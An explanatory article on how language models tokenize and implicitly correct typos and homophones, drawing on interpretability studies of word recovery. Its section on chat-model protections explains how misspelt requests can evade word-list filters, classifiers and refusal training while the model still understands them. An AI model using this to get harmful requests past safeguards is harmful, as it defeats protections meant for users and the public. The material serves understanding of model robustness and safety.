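# How language models correct typos and homophones, and why misspelt requests can get past safety filters

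## What is a typo or a homophone to a language model?

A large language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict how text continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and their users make spelling mistakes. In the textbook chapter *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give estimated error rates of 1–2% for carefully retyped printed text and 10–15% for web queries. Most of these errors do little harm. A user who asks for a "bananna bread recipie" will normally get a recipe for banana bread, often without any comment on the spelling, even though the model has no separate step for correcting it.

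This tolerance also matters for safety. Developers try to stop their systems from helping with dangerous or illegal requests, and some of their checks depend on how a request is worded. A misspelling may change the wording enough for a check to miss the request while the model still recovers its meaning. Whether that happens depends on the form in which a typed word reaches the model, which does not receive it as a string of letters.

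### From letters to tokens

A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into units called tokens. In *Words and Tokens*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain byte-pair encoding, one of the two widely used methods. Developers run it on a sample of text before they train the model. It starts with single characters, joins the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token, and repeats. In the chapter's toy corpus, "set new new renew reset renew", the pair "n" and "e" occurs four times and merges first. Next, "ne" merges with "w", and a few rounds later "new" and "renew" are both tokens. Real tokenizers use tens of thousands of merges and have vocabularies of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The tokenizer applies the same merges to new text in the same order. Most English words stay whole, but rarer ones are split, so "lower" might become "low" and "er" if it never occurred in the sample. At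 worst, the tokenizer splits a string into single letters or bytes, so it can turn any spelling into tokens.

Each token has an identification number, which picks out one row of a table. As Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) explain in *TokSuite*, that row is a vector, a list of numbers, which enters the model. The model does not receive the token's letters. If two tokens differ by a single letter, their identification numbers don't reflect how similar their spellings are, and any resemblance between their vectors has to come from training.

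So a small typo can greatly change what the model receives. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "young", which is a single token in some models. If one inserted letter turns it into "youneg", the tokenizer produces "you" and "neg". The model then receives a common pronoun followed by a fragment, in two positions instead of one, and neither vector is the vector for "young". *LiteToken* (2026) describes a similar case in which a third "s" in "assembly" splits the word in two, and the second token, "sembly", is so rare that some models may handle it badly.

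Tokenizers differ in where they split a misspelt word. Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of "doctor", whose misspellings are split differently by different models' tokenizers. A common typo may even remain whole. If the tokenizer was built from a sample with plenty of unedited web text, "teh" could have its own token, and the model would then have had many chances to learn what it means. Some models instead work on bytes, the small units in which computers store characters. A typo then changes a byte or two and leaves the rest of the word intact, but the sequences are much longer.

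Even a correctly spelt word can reach a language model in many forms. Rabe and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, counted 22 distinct tokens that GPT-4's tokenizer produces for variants of "strawberry" with and without a leading space, capitalised, and next to special characters. Any model has to learn that all these sequences are the same word. From this angle, a misspelling is one more, rarer variant.

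Models can be poor at identifying the letters inside a token. Chai, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tokenization Falling Short*, asked models for the letter at a given position in a word, such as the fourth in "dual". Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, got 1% right with no worked examples in the prompt and 55% with three. Some of the improvement probably came from the examples showing the answer format, since the test accepted only exact matches, but 55% is still poor for a task that is trivial for anyone who can see the letters.

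### Layers and hidden states

Each token's vector then passes through a stack of layers. *Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a chapter on the network design behind almost all current language models, gives a range of 12 to 96 or more layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token position, and these intermediate vectors are called hidden states. The vector for "bank" starts out the same in every sentence. If "pond" came earlier in the sentence, the hidden state for "bank" will, after some layers, have moved towards the side of a river and away from finance.

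Two operations do this work. The first is attention, which carries information between positions. In simplified form, the result at position i is a weighted sum of the vectors up to and including that position:

aᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼxⱼ, summed over all j ≤ i

Here xⱼ is the vector at position j, and the weight αᵢⱼ increases with the similarity between xⱼ and xᵢ. The weights add up to one. A layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel, and each head learns its own way of measuring similarity. The condition j ≤ i means that information flows only forwards through the text, so in "youneg" the hidden state at "you" cannot draw on "neg". If the network rebuilds the word "young" from its fragments (word recovery), it has to do so at the last fragment or later, where the hidden state can draw on both fragments and everything earlier in the message.

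The second operation, the feed-forward network, processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of learned weights, sets negative values to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The intermediate values are called neurons. The original 2017 design had 2,048 neurons per layer and hidden states of 512 numbers. Many researchers regard neurons as places where a model stores knowledge, and Tsuji and colleagues look for neurons that respond specifically to typos. Both operations add their output to the existing vector instead of overwriting it, so a trace of the original token can persist while the layers build a richer representation. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for each token in the vocabulary, and the system uses these probabilities to pick the next token.

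Hidden states are vectors of numbers, and researchers usually test what information they hold by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from the hidden state. If the probe does clearly better than the same classifier given random vectors, the hidden state holds information about that property. The property might be grammatical, or it might be whether a request is malicious, so a probe can also serve as a safety filter.

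### The kinds of misspelling

In their survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) find no settled definition of a misspelling in either linguistics or computing. They report that some sociolinguists dislike the word because it treats as a fault what may be a deliberate variation. For this subject, it is convenient to use the word in its broadest sense, to mean any non-standard spelling, accidental or deliberate. A typo is then an accidental misspelling in which a writer inserts, deletes or substitutes a letter, or swaps two.

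For a language model, what a slip produces matters more than how it came about. "Youneg" is not a word, and a program with a dictionary can flag it without looking at the rest of the sentence. "Form" typed for "from" is also a simple swap, but it produces another English word, so the tokenizer passes on an ordinary token. The same is true of "minuets" typed for "minutes" in "in about fifteen minuets". Jurafsky and Martin explain in their chapter on spelling correction that these real-word errors are much harder to detect because any word in the text could be one.

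They are also common. *Combining Trigram-based and Feature-based Methods for Context-Sensitive Spelling Correction*, a 1996 paper, cites an analysis in which up to 15% of simple typing slips produced another valid word, which a dictionary check would miss. The share is higher when confusions between words are also counted, but how much higher is unclear. The 1996 paper and Jurafsky and Martin both cite a 1992 survey by Kukich, but the paper gives a range of 25% to over 50% of all spelling errors, while Jurafsky and Martin give 25% to 40%.

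Homophones, words that sound alike but differ in spelling, cause many of these confusions, such as "piece" for "peace" or "their" for "there". A human reader can use the sound to recover the intended word. It is less obvious that a model trained only on text can do so, because tokenizers don't encode pronunciation, and "their" and "there" reach the model as two unrelated numbers. Yet a model can still learn something about pronunciation. McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, trained a probe on the token vectors of a small Llama model to predict which English speech sounds a word contains. It was right for about 96% of single-token words, compared with 42% when they used random vectors.

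*How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (Liao and Shi, 2026) reports a more modest result from a harder test, which probed for rhyme but left out pairs with the same last three letters so that spelling alone would not reveal the answer. On Llama 3.1 8B the probe reached about 80% at best, where guessing gives 50%. Putting slashes between the letters of each word, which forces the tokenizer to separate them, raised the figure to 85%, so whole-word tokens apparently obscure some of the sound. Language models show a similar weakness in Chinese, which has many homophones. In *Phun-Bench* (2026), people recovered the intended word from a homophone almost every time, and models did so less reliably. The models did better in two steps, first from the word to its pronunciation in Latin letters and then to the target, which suggests that they do not link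 homophones directly.

A phonetic misspelling such as "dezain" for "design" also keeps the sound, but it isn't a real word. Replacing a letter with a digit, as in "cl0sed", keeps the word's look instead. Sperduti and Moreo note that people can read such substitutions with little trouble.

| Kind of misspelling | Example | What usually reaches the model | How a checker can detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
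| Typo giving a non-word | "youneg" for "young" | Fragments | Dictionary or context |
| Phonetic misspelling | "dezain" for "design" | Fragments | Dictionary or context |
| Digit for a letter | "cl0sed" for "closed" | Fragments | Dictionary or context |
| Typo giving a real word | "form" for "from" | One ordinary token | Context only |
| Homophone | "their" for "there" | One ordinary token | Context only |

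"You" and "neg" are valid tokens too, since a tokenizer can produce nothing else. But "form" and "their" are complete words that appear often in the model's training data with meanings of their own. Only the surrounding words can show that the writer meant something else.

### Correction on request and correction unasked

In explicit correction, a user asks a model to fix a text and the model returns the corrected version. Chai and colleagues tested something close to this by having models unscramble "nad" into "and". In implicit correction, the model answers as if the text had been right, as it did with the banana bread. Chai and colleagues tested this by altering the letters in ordinary exam questions and checking whether the models still answered correctly. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. For example, a model may answer a question correctly because the undamaged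 words were enough, without working out what the damaged word was.

Implicit correction can also occur where it is unwanted. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) examined models that transcribe scanned historical documents from Uruguay, where the original spelling should be preserved. One model, Qwen 3.6, corrected "avejas" to the standard "abejas" (bees) but left "permamentes" unchanged. The first is a phonetic misspelling, because "b" and "v" sound the same in Spanish, and the second is a plain typo. A single pair of words is far too little evidence to conclude that this difference explains the result.

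### The protections around a chat model

A misspelt harmful request depends on implicit correction, since the sender is not asking the model to fix the spelling. This correction happens inside a larger system. Companies that offer chat assistants often add an input filter, which checks the user's message before the model answers. The filter may be a list of forbidden words, a classifier or a probe. After the model's initial training on text, developers usually also give it refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. An output filter may then check the answer before the user sees it. Not every system has all of these, and an open model that someone runs on their own computer may have only the refusal training.

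Misspelling affects each safeguard differently. A word list compares letters. A classifier may have its own tokenizer and training data, so it may split and interpret a misspelt word differently from the main model. Refusal training acts through the main model's hidden states, so its effect depends on the states that a misspelt request produces. The output filter examines the answer, which may no longer contain the misspelling because models mostly write in standard spelling.

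A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give an answer its safety measures should have prevented. A misspelt request is therefore a jailbreak only if it gets past those measures and the model can still understand it well enough to answer. Using misspellings to evade filters is older than chat assistants. Sperduti and Moreo describe misspellings that people designed to slip past spam filters and content moderation, expecting human recipients to read them easily. In a chat system, the recipient is the model. A misspelling may affect the input filter, the refusal training and the model's understanding differently.

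## Why does learning to predict text teach a model to correct it?

In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, a language model has only one task, predicting the next token. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more probable. Much of the text comes from the web, where people misspell words, and a model that doesn't infer which words they meant will often predict the next word badly.

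In their survey, Sperduti and Moreo date the spread of misspellings to around 2010. Before then, most web pages had gone through some editing. Since then, social networks, blogs and forums have added huge amounts of text that people write quickly and don't check. Public text also preserves many corrections. Hagiwara and Mita (2019), in *GitHub Typo Corpus*, collected more than 350,000 edits that fix errors, in over 15 languages, from GitHub, where programmers share code and record every change. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) drew over 40,000 typos from Wikipedia's edit histories. If a web crawler visits a page before and after such an edit, both versions can end up in the training text.

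Even instructions to language models contain errors. For *PromptSet* (2024), researchers ran a spell checker over prompts that programmers had written in public code. After they removed capitalised words and words with underscores, 16,989 suspected errors remained. Two of the researchers checked 200 of these by hand and judged 33–40% to be real, which implies a typo in roughly one prompt in eight.

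### A typed word as evidence

A typed word is evidence of what the writer meant, and the evidence may be faulty. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each candidate word:

P(word | string, context) ∝ P(string | word) × P(word | context)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is the probability that someone who meant this word would type this string, and the second is the probability of the word given the rest of the text. The formula assumes that slips depend only on the intended word. Designers of spelling correctors used this formula, which they called the "noisy channel", long before today's language models.

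Take the sentence "I am originally form New York". The numbers in this table are invented.

| Intended word | Probability from context | Probability of typing "form" | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "from" | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 90% |
| "form" | 0.0001 | 0.999 | 0.0000999 | 10% |

Other words would also fit after "originally", but the table leaves them out because hardly anyone would type "form" for them. The writer probably meant "from", even though only one "from" in a thousand is typed as "form". The context makes "from" 9,000 times more likely than "form", while the typed string is 999 times more likely if the writer meant "form", so the odds are about 9 to 1 for "from". If the context made "form" ten times more probable, at 0.001, the literal reading would be slightly more likely. A model therefore needs very strong context to detect a typo that produces a real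 word. "Youneg" is easier to correct, because no other word explains the string nearly as well as "young" does.

Pre-training never asks the model for the intended word. It only asks for the next token, but the intended word affects the answer:

P(next | string, context) = Σ P(next | word, context) × P(word | string, context), summed over the candidate words

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "New" follows "I am originally from" 5% of the time and follows a genuine "form" in that position 0.01% of the time. A model that reads "form" literally gives "New" a probability of 0.01%, while one that weighs both readings gives it about 4.5%, which is 450 times higher. Training rewards the second model at every misspelling where the intended word helps to predict what follows.

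A real network could fall short of this ideal predictor. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small networks on artificial sequences. The processes that generated the sequences switch between conditions the network never observes, much as a reader never observes the intended word. For each sequence, the researchers could calculate the probability an ideal observer would assign to each condition. One process had three conditions and produced the symbols A, B and C. After a network had learned to predict the next symbol, they found the ideal observer's probabilities in its hidden states, including the fractal pattern those probabilities form. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it disappeared when they shuffled which probabilities belonged to which sequence. A follow-up, *Constrained belief updates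 explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), describes how the ideal observer updates its probabilities with each new symbol, again by Bayes' rule.

Not every next-token predictor is guaranteed to work this way. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that, for some kinds of sequence, the vector from which such a model computes its prediction can lack the full set of probabilities. This is compatible with the result from Shai and colleagues. In another of the processes they studied, the probabilities were missing from the last layer but recoverable from all the layers together. Both papers deal with abstract sequences, so they don't show how a large model handles a misspelt word internally.

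### Why the likeliest text has no typos

*Making the Most of your Model*, a doctoral thesis (Yoshida, 2023), explains why correct spelling has an advantage even in a model that imitates error-filled text and so should produce errors too. Suppose a text has 100 sentences, each with a 5% chance of containing a typo. The average text then has five typos, and only about 0.6% of texts have none (0.95^100), but the text without typos is still more likely than any other single text.

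Learning to predict text teaches a model to correct it because a sentence can be spelt correctly in only one way but misspelt in many. If a sentence is spelt correctly 95% of the time and otherwise contains one of 50 equally likely typos, each misspelt version has a probability of 0.1%. A text of 100 such sentences is about 30 times as likely to contain exactly five typos as none, but there are more than 20 quadrillion versions with five typos, and each is far less likely than the clean text.

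The argument depends on errors being varied. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) gives an example where they are not. A sentence has 20 equally good translations, but some of the training examples contain one of ten fixed bad outputs instead. Once the bad outputs make up more than a third of the examples, each bad output is more likely than any single good translation. By the same reasoning, if a misspelling were more common than the standard form in a model's training text, the model would favour the misspelling.

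How the system picks tokens also affects how many errors it makes. If it draws them at random according to the model's probabilities, its output will contain about as many errors as the training text. Yoshida and colleagues note that the usual methods favour likelier tokens. Some of these methods promote standard spelling by excluding the least likely tokens, and others by lowering the "temperature", a setting that controls how strongly the system prefers likely tokens.

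### How often context settles the matter

The "from" example works only because "from" and "form" rarely fit the same place. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, measured how far this holds for English. "Typoglycemia" is a popular name for people's ability to read words whose inner letters are scrambled. They kept the first and last letter of every word and sorted the rest alphabetically, to imitate a reader who ignores the order of the inner letters. This turns "embedding" into "ebddeimng", and both "from" and "form" into "form".

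The British National Corpus is a collection of about 100 million words of British English, with 1,094,782 distinct word forms. Sorting the letters of each form, except the first and last, made only 1,372 forms, or about 0.1%, identical to another. Sorting all the letters raised the number to 13,904, or 1.3%.

Ambiguous words are more common in running text than the figure of 0.1% suggests. The researchers counted anything between two spaces as a word form, so the total must include many names, numbers and oddities that occur only once or twice. The 1,372 ambiguous forms include very common words such as "from" and "could", and each occurs 1,828 times on average. Together they account for about 2.5 million words, or roughly one in 40 in the corpus. A reader of scrambled English would therefore often need context to tell which word was meant.

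The researchers tested this with BERT, an older language model that fills gaps in sentences using the words on both sides. They blanked out each ambiguous word and compared BERT's scores for the possible originals. The right word scored highest in 96.58% of 2,551,690 sentences. In the version with all letters sorted, it scored highest in 97.01% of 36 million. Accuracy was 99.7% for "from" and "form" and 99.9% for "could" and "cloud", but only 39.1% for "spectre" and "sceptre", which is worse than chance. BERT also did poorly on "enquire" and "Enrique" (47.5%). In "I enquire, as I sit down on the floor beside him", it gave the name the higher score.

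This was an easier task than reading misspelt text, because the rest of each sentence was intact and BERT had to choose only among words with the same letters. The paper gives no score for always picking the more common candidate, a strategy that would do very well on a pair like "from" and "form". The test does show that P(word | context), the second factor in the formula, is usually enough to identify the right word in English when there are only a few candidates. It doesn't test the first factor, because BERT never saw the scrambled word.

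Sperduti and Moreo then trained three small BERT models from scratch on English Wikipedia: one on the original text, one with the inner letters of each word sorted, and one with all the letters of each word sorted. They left words of fewer than four letters unchanged. They compared the models by their average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

After 500,000 training steps, the model trained on clean text scored 0.712, the one trained on words with sorted inner letters 0.675, and the one trained on fully sorted words 0.694. After two million steps, the inner-letter model rose to 0.709, while the fully sorted model stayed at 0.694. The researchers conclude that sorting the inner letters mostly disguises information, which longer training can recover, and that sorting all the letters destroys some of it. But they give no score for the clean model beyond 500,000 steps, and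 it might have improved too. Both scrambled models did badly at judging whether sentences were grammatical, scoring 0.106 and 0.072 at 500,000 steps, against an already low 0.195 for the clean model.

We can infer little about typos from these results, because each word was scrambled the same way every time. "Person" was always "peorsn", so the model could learn "peorsn" like any other word. The experiment does show that a model can learn what an odd string means from the words around it. Models probably learn very common misspellings such as "teh" this way, without needing information about their letters.

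### How models learn the letters inside tokens

A rare misspelling, by contrast, may never have appeared in the model's training data. To connect "youneg" with "young", the model needs some information about which letters the tokens contain, which the tokenizer doesn't provide. Models learn some of this information anyway. *Models In a Spelling Bee* (Itzhak and Levy, 2021) found that the token vectors of two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, held enough information to spell up to a third of their vocabularies correctly. *The “spelling miracle”*, an essay on GPT-3, reports that the model correctly spelt about 85% of the tokens tested, after a single worked example.

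Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, used probes to predict from a token's vector whether the token contains a given letter. The probes were generally more accurate for larger models. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, measured an accuracy of 88.0% across the whole alphabet for a model named GPT-J, where guessing would give 50%. Long tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, so they also matched the lengths of tokens with and without the letter, and accuracy fell to 84.0%. The essay on GPT-3 quotes about 94% for GPT-J from the 2022 paper, which is too high because, according to Sato and Sasano, that paper's headline results apply only to the letter "z".

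Kaushal and Mahowald suggest that part of this knowledge comes from the many forms, including typos, in which a model can receive the same word. Learning the letters covers all these forms, even ones that were not in the training text, so the model doesn't have to learn each one separately. They tested this on simple word-vector models by sometimes splitting words in unusual ways, for example splitting "schematics" into "schema" and "tics" instead of "sche", "mat" and "ics". The models learned the most about letters when one word in ten was split unusually. They learned less with more variation, perhaps because each token then appeared less often. If Kaushal and Mahowald are right, misspellings in the training text help a model learn letters, which helps it read other misspellings.

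Sato and Sasano looked for further sources by training a small GPT-style model again and again on altered text or with an altered tokenizer. With ordinary English web text, their probe reached 66.7%. They found several contributions:

- **Spelling patterns.** English restricts which letters can follow which. When the researchers cut words into three-letter chunks ("ent", "erp", "ris", "e"), the probe scored 80.3% on chunks from inside words, where the preceding letters give clues, and 50.1% on chunks that begin a word.
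- **The tokenizer's merges.** Even on text made of random letters, the probe reached 58.2%. Which pairs of letters the tokenizer joins first determines where it splits a string, so the order of the tokens gives away something about their letters.
- **Grammar and meaning.** Plurals tend to end in "s" and adverbs in "ly", and words such as "slip", "slide" and "slope" share both letters and sense. In a model with whole words as tokens, removing the grammatical endings lowered the score from 61.2% to 57.3%.

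None of these clues requires a typo. The experiments did not isolate the effect of misspellings and could not rule out that the web text included word lists or spelling lessons. It is also unclear whether much larger models rely on the same clues.

Teaching a model to spell explicitly may add little to what it learns from predicting text. When Itzhak and Levy gave a model information about the letters in its tokens at the start of training, it learned to predict text at almost the same rate as a model without that information.

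### Training on deliberately damaged text

Some models do get direct practice in repairing text. In denoising training, developers damage a text and train the model to restore the original. BERT's standard training, for example, selects 15% of the tokens, then replaces most of those with a blank and a tenth of them with random tokens. The random tokens are wrong words, though rarely ones that a person would type by mistake.

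Specialised spelling correctors train on more realistic errors. In *Spelling Correction with Denoising Transformer* (2021), Kuznetsov and Urdiales built one for the search box of HubSpot, a software company. They found 195,000 cases in 94 million search queries where a user had apparently mistyped a query and then corrected it. Substituted letters made up 39% of the errors, inserted letters 33%, missing letters 18% and swapped letters 11%. Many substitutions involved neighbouring keys or similar sounds, and typos were more common towards the end of a query. They then added artificial typos based on these patterns to all 94 million queries and trained a small model to undo them.

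To test whether realism mattered, they trained an identical model on uniformly random typos. It corrected 43.70% of the real search typos, while the model trained on realistic typos corrected 56.84%. The gap is partly due to the choice of test, because the realistic typos copied the patterns of the same search data. In a second comparison, with models trained on books and tested on common misspellings from Wikipedia, the gap was smaller. The model trained on realistic typos scored 65.92%, and the one trained on random typos scored 63.58%. In terms of the formula, realistic typos gave the models better practice with P(string | word), which describes the errors that people really make.

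A corrector also has to learn when to leave text unchanged. The HubSpot researchers point out that neural correctors tend to wrongly change rare names and unfinished queries. They trained their own model on many such queries, with and without added typos, and it learned to copy its input unless a correction was nearly certain. In use, it changed 1.5% of queries.

Other researchers have applied the same approach to whole sentences. *A Methodology for Generative Spelling Correction via Natural Spelling Errors Emulation* (2023) describes a Russian corrector that trained on 6.6 million pairs of damaged and correct texts, with ten times the usual number of errors per sentence. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) found that training on artificial letter errors made translation models better at handling natural misspellings. The improvement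 did not seem to extend to social media posts, probably because they differ from standard language in many ways besides spelling.

### Do errors in the training text cause the tolerance?

General-purpose models get most of their practice at correcting text from errors that happen to be on the web, and developers could reduce the number of errors by cleaning the text or replacing it with text written by other models. Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *Rephrasing the Web*, had a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner styles, which made training faster. They still mixed the rewritten pages with the originals in equal parts, partly because they wanted their models to handle users' typos. This design decision was based on the reasoning above, so it isn't evidence for it.

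*Physics of Language Models* (2023) comes closest to testing this directly, though it used artificial grammars in place of English. The researchers trained models the size of a small GPT-2 on strings of a few hundred symbols that followed strict rules. They then randomly replaced some symbols in the opening of a string, gave it to each model, and checked whether the model's continuation was correct for the original opening. Models trained only on correct strings succeeded about 30% of the time. Training on damaged strings raised this to about 79%, 82% or 60%, depending on the kind of damage. Damaging a tenth of the training strings worked about as well as damaging all of them.

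Those success rates applied when the model strongly favoured its likeliest symbols. When it instead drew symbols at random according to their probabilities, a damaged opening always led to further mistakes, while a correct opening mostly led to a correct continuation. The models had learned both a correct mode and a faulty one, and the opening influenced which they followed. Similarly, a model that has only had pre-training may answer a badly written English prompt with more bad writing, because careless passages on the web tend to stay careless. The paper suggests that a model may need further training on following instructions to stay in the correct mode however randomly it picks symbols. Understanding a misspelling and replying in standard spelling are separate abilities, and pre-training encourages the first more reliably than the second.

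Broken rules in an artificial grammar are very different from misspelt English words. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) varies the amount of noise in real web text, but the noise consists of corrupted or reordered tokens, and the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they handled misspelt words. Comparisons between existing models are no substitute for a controlled experiment. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* found that the mT5 family of models coped best with real typos and suggests that its massive training data was the likely reason, but the models compared also differed in size and design.

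No published experiment appears to have trained otherwise identical language models on the same text with and without its ordinary misspellings, then tested them on misspelt input. The claim that errors in the training text make models tolerant of misspellings therefore rests on indirect evidence. A model trained only on correctly spelt text might still do fairly well, since it could learn to use context and would learn many of the letters in its tokens, but it would have no examples of the mistakes people actually make to learn from.

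## How does a misspelt word regain its meaning inside the network?

A language model's input consists of tokens, and the "neg" in "youneg" has no meaning that would suggest youth. Somewhere between the first layer and the last, though, the network might turn the fragments into something like the word "young" and use that in the layers that follow. A common explanation of why chat assistants cope with typos is that language models attend to units of meaning and not to characters. This is wrong about the input but could be right about a later stage.

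Researchers have tested this by checking whether the whole word can be read from the model's hidden states, and by damaging that representation to see whether the model still works without it. They need full access to a model's internals, so they use open models, most of which are much smaller than the leading chat assistants. Many of the experiments use correctly spelt words cut into unusual fragments, which are easier to control than real typos.

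### An inner lexicon

The best-known account, *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024), proposes that language models have an "inner lexicon", a stock of words that the network can recognise from fragments, including many that have no token of their own. Attention first carries information from a word's earlier fragments to its last one. Feed-forward layers then add a vector for the whole word to the hidden state at that position.

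Their first experiment tested whether a model distinguishes words from nonwords. They took 10,000 English words that Llama 2's tokenizer splits into two to four tokens, and made nonwords by shuffling the fragments between words, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. A simple classifier then used the hidden state at the last fragment to tell the two groups apart. It did little better than chance in the first layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, but was right 89% of the time at layer 13. With the second-to-last fragment instead, it reached only 61%, so most of the difference appears once the word is complete.

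To find out which word the hidden state represents, the researchers took words with their own token, such as "cats", and split them into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they compared the hidden state at "ts" with the input vectors of all the tokens in the vocabulary and counted the word as retrieved if "cats" was the closest match. The retrieval rate peaked at just over 80% around layer 15 of 32 and then fell, possibly because later layers increasingly represent the next token instead of the current word. The method retrieved 93.2% of the words in at least one layer.

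Typos were harder than words split into unusual pieces, because a typo changes the letters or their order. When the researchers swapped two neighbouring letters, deleted one or inserted one, accuracy peaked at only about 40%, and no layer gave the right answer for about a third of the words. The test was also strict, since a word that ranked second counted as a failure.

Words that normally take several tokens have no single vector to compare with. For these, the researchers wrote a new prompt asking the model to repeat a word, and put the hidden state from the original word's last token in the word's place. With states from the best layers, the model wrote out the right word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, it failed with states from every layer. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model's inner lexicon may not include these words, though the test may also miss some that it does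 include.

The evidence for the feed-forward layers' role comes from cancelling some of their outputs. The researchers cut words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", and looked for feed-forward outputs that matched the whole word. These occurred in about 5% of layers. Cancelling them reduced retrieval of the whole word from 85% to 18%, while cancelling the same number of random outputs made almost no difference. The researchers also asked the model for the capitals of countries whose names they had cut in two, and it was right 88% of the time. Cancelling random feed-forward outputs lowered this to 74%, and cancelling those that matched the country's name lowered it to 41%.

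### How two fragments become one word

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, looked more closely at the early layers of the same Llama 2 model. They split single-token words in two and, near the end of the network, compared the hidden state at the last fragment with the hidden state for the intact word. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. "Poor", split into "po" and "or", scored 0.91, while "error", split into "err" and "or", scored 0.48.

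A model's ability to recover the meaning of a split word can depend on where the word is split. When "advanced" was split into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted much the same continuations as after the whole word, such as "technology". When it was split into "advance" and "d", the network failed to join the fragments, and its predictions included "raft" and "iet", which would turn the stray "d" into "draft" or "diet".

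To find where the model joins the fragments of a word, Busigin and Pinter copied vectors from one run of the model into another, a method called activation patching. "Poor" and "error" both end in the fragment "or", so any difference at that position must come from the fragment before it. They took the output of the second layer's attention at "or" in "poor" and substituted it for the corresponding output in "error". The final hidden state moved towards "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, this replacement closed 53% of the gap between a failed reconstruction and a successful one, more than replacing the attention output of any other layer did. In a separate comparison, the effect was about eight times larger for split words than for ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat".

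The researchers then used pairs with the same first fragment, such as "folder" and "food", which both begin with "fo". Replacing the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, because attention carried nearly the same information in both words. Replacing the output of the second layer's feed-forward network closed 53%. Attention therefore passes on information about the first fragment, and the feed-forward network combines it with the second.

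Longer words take more layers to reconstruct, partly because the middle fragments pass information on to the last one. Reconstruction was mostly complete by layer 2 for words split into two fragments and by layer 6 for words split into six. (Busigin and Pinter count layers from zero, so their layer 1 is the second layer.) They found the same division of labour in twelve models from eight families. Models with an older method of encoding word order needed 5 to 10 layers for this process, while those with the method that is now common needed 1 to 5.

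Busigin and Pinter dispute Kaplan and colleagues' view that the feed-forward layers look words up as if in a dictionary. When they scaled the second layer's feed-forward output from zero up to its normal strength, similarity to the intact word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. They argue that a lookup would have produced a sudden jump. But a vector fetched from a dictionary would also take effect gradually if scaled up from zero, so this evidence is weaker than it may seem. Kaplan and colleagues had also already described the lexicon as a "soft" one that combines several vectors to form a word. "Lexicon" is best taken loosely, because the network can produce a representation of a word from its pieces but nobody has found a list of entries.

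Busigin and Pinter used only correctly spelt words. Each had its own token, because the method needs the intact word for comparison. The second layer may treat "youneg" in much the same way as it treats these words. Kaplan and colleagues found that misspelt and split words emerge at similar depths, but they did not trace the typos through individual components.

### Does the model use the recovered word?

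A word could show up in the hidden states without affecting the answer. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* by giving models correctly spelt multiple-choice questions, such as "What is natural gas?", with a separate token for every letter.

The researchers call the rebuilding of the normal tokens "word recovery". At each layer, they compared the hidden state of every letter with the input vectors of the whole vocabulary and noted the five best matches. The recovery score for layer ℓ is

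R(ℓ) = |T ∩ P(ℓ)| / |T|

Here T is the set of different tokens in the normally tokenized question, and P(ℓ) is the set of matches found at layer ℓ. If a question has ten different tokens and six of them are among the matches, the score is 60%. The formula also counts a token found at the wrong place in the question, but a stricter version that searched only the token's own letters gave only slightly lower scores. Across three models and four sets of questions, the highest score in any layer ranged from 51.1% to 96.8%.

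Yang and colleagues then removed the recovered words. Each token t has a vector w in the table that the model uses to produce its output. At the positions of the token's letters, they changed the hidden state h as follows:

h ← h − ⟨h, w⟩w

The term ⟨h, w⟩ measures how strongly h points in the direction of w. If w has length one, the subtraction removes the part of h that lies along w and leaves the part at right angles to w unchanged. The researchers applied this subtraction at every layer from a chosen one to the end of the network. Accuracy dropped substantially when they began in the early layers where words first became recoverable, and hardly changed when they began late. They conclude that the model relies on the recovered words in the early layers and no longer uses them by the later layers. Starting earlier also means editing more layers, which may explain part of the difference.

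Their other intervention blocked attention between letters of the same word. In one example, they asked for the capital of France and blocked attention only among the letters of "France". The probability of "Paris" fell from 0.9998 to 0.18, close to "Rome" at 0.17 and "Berlin" at 0.12. The most likely answers were still capital cities, but the model could no longer reliably identify the country. On the full sets of questions, blocking this attention from the early layers onwards lowered accuracy much more than blocking it only in later layers. Blocking it in just the first five layers reduced the recovery scores of all three models.

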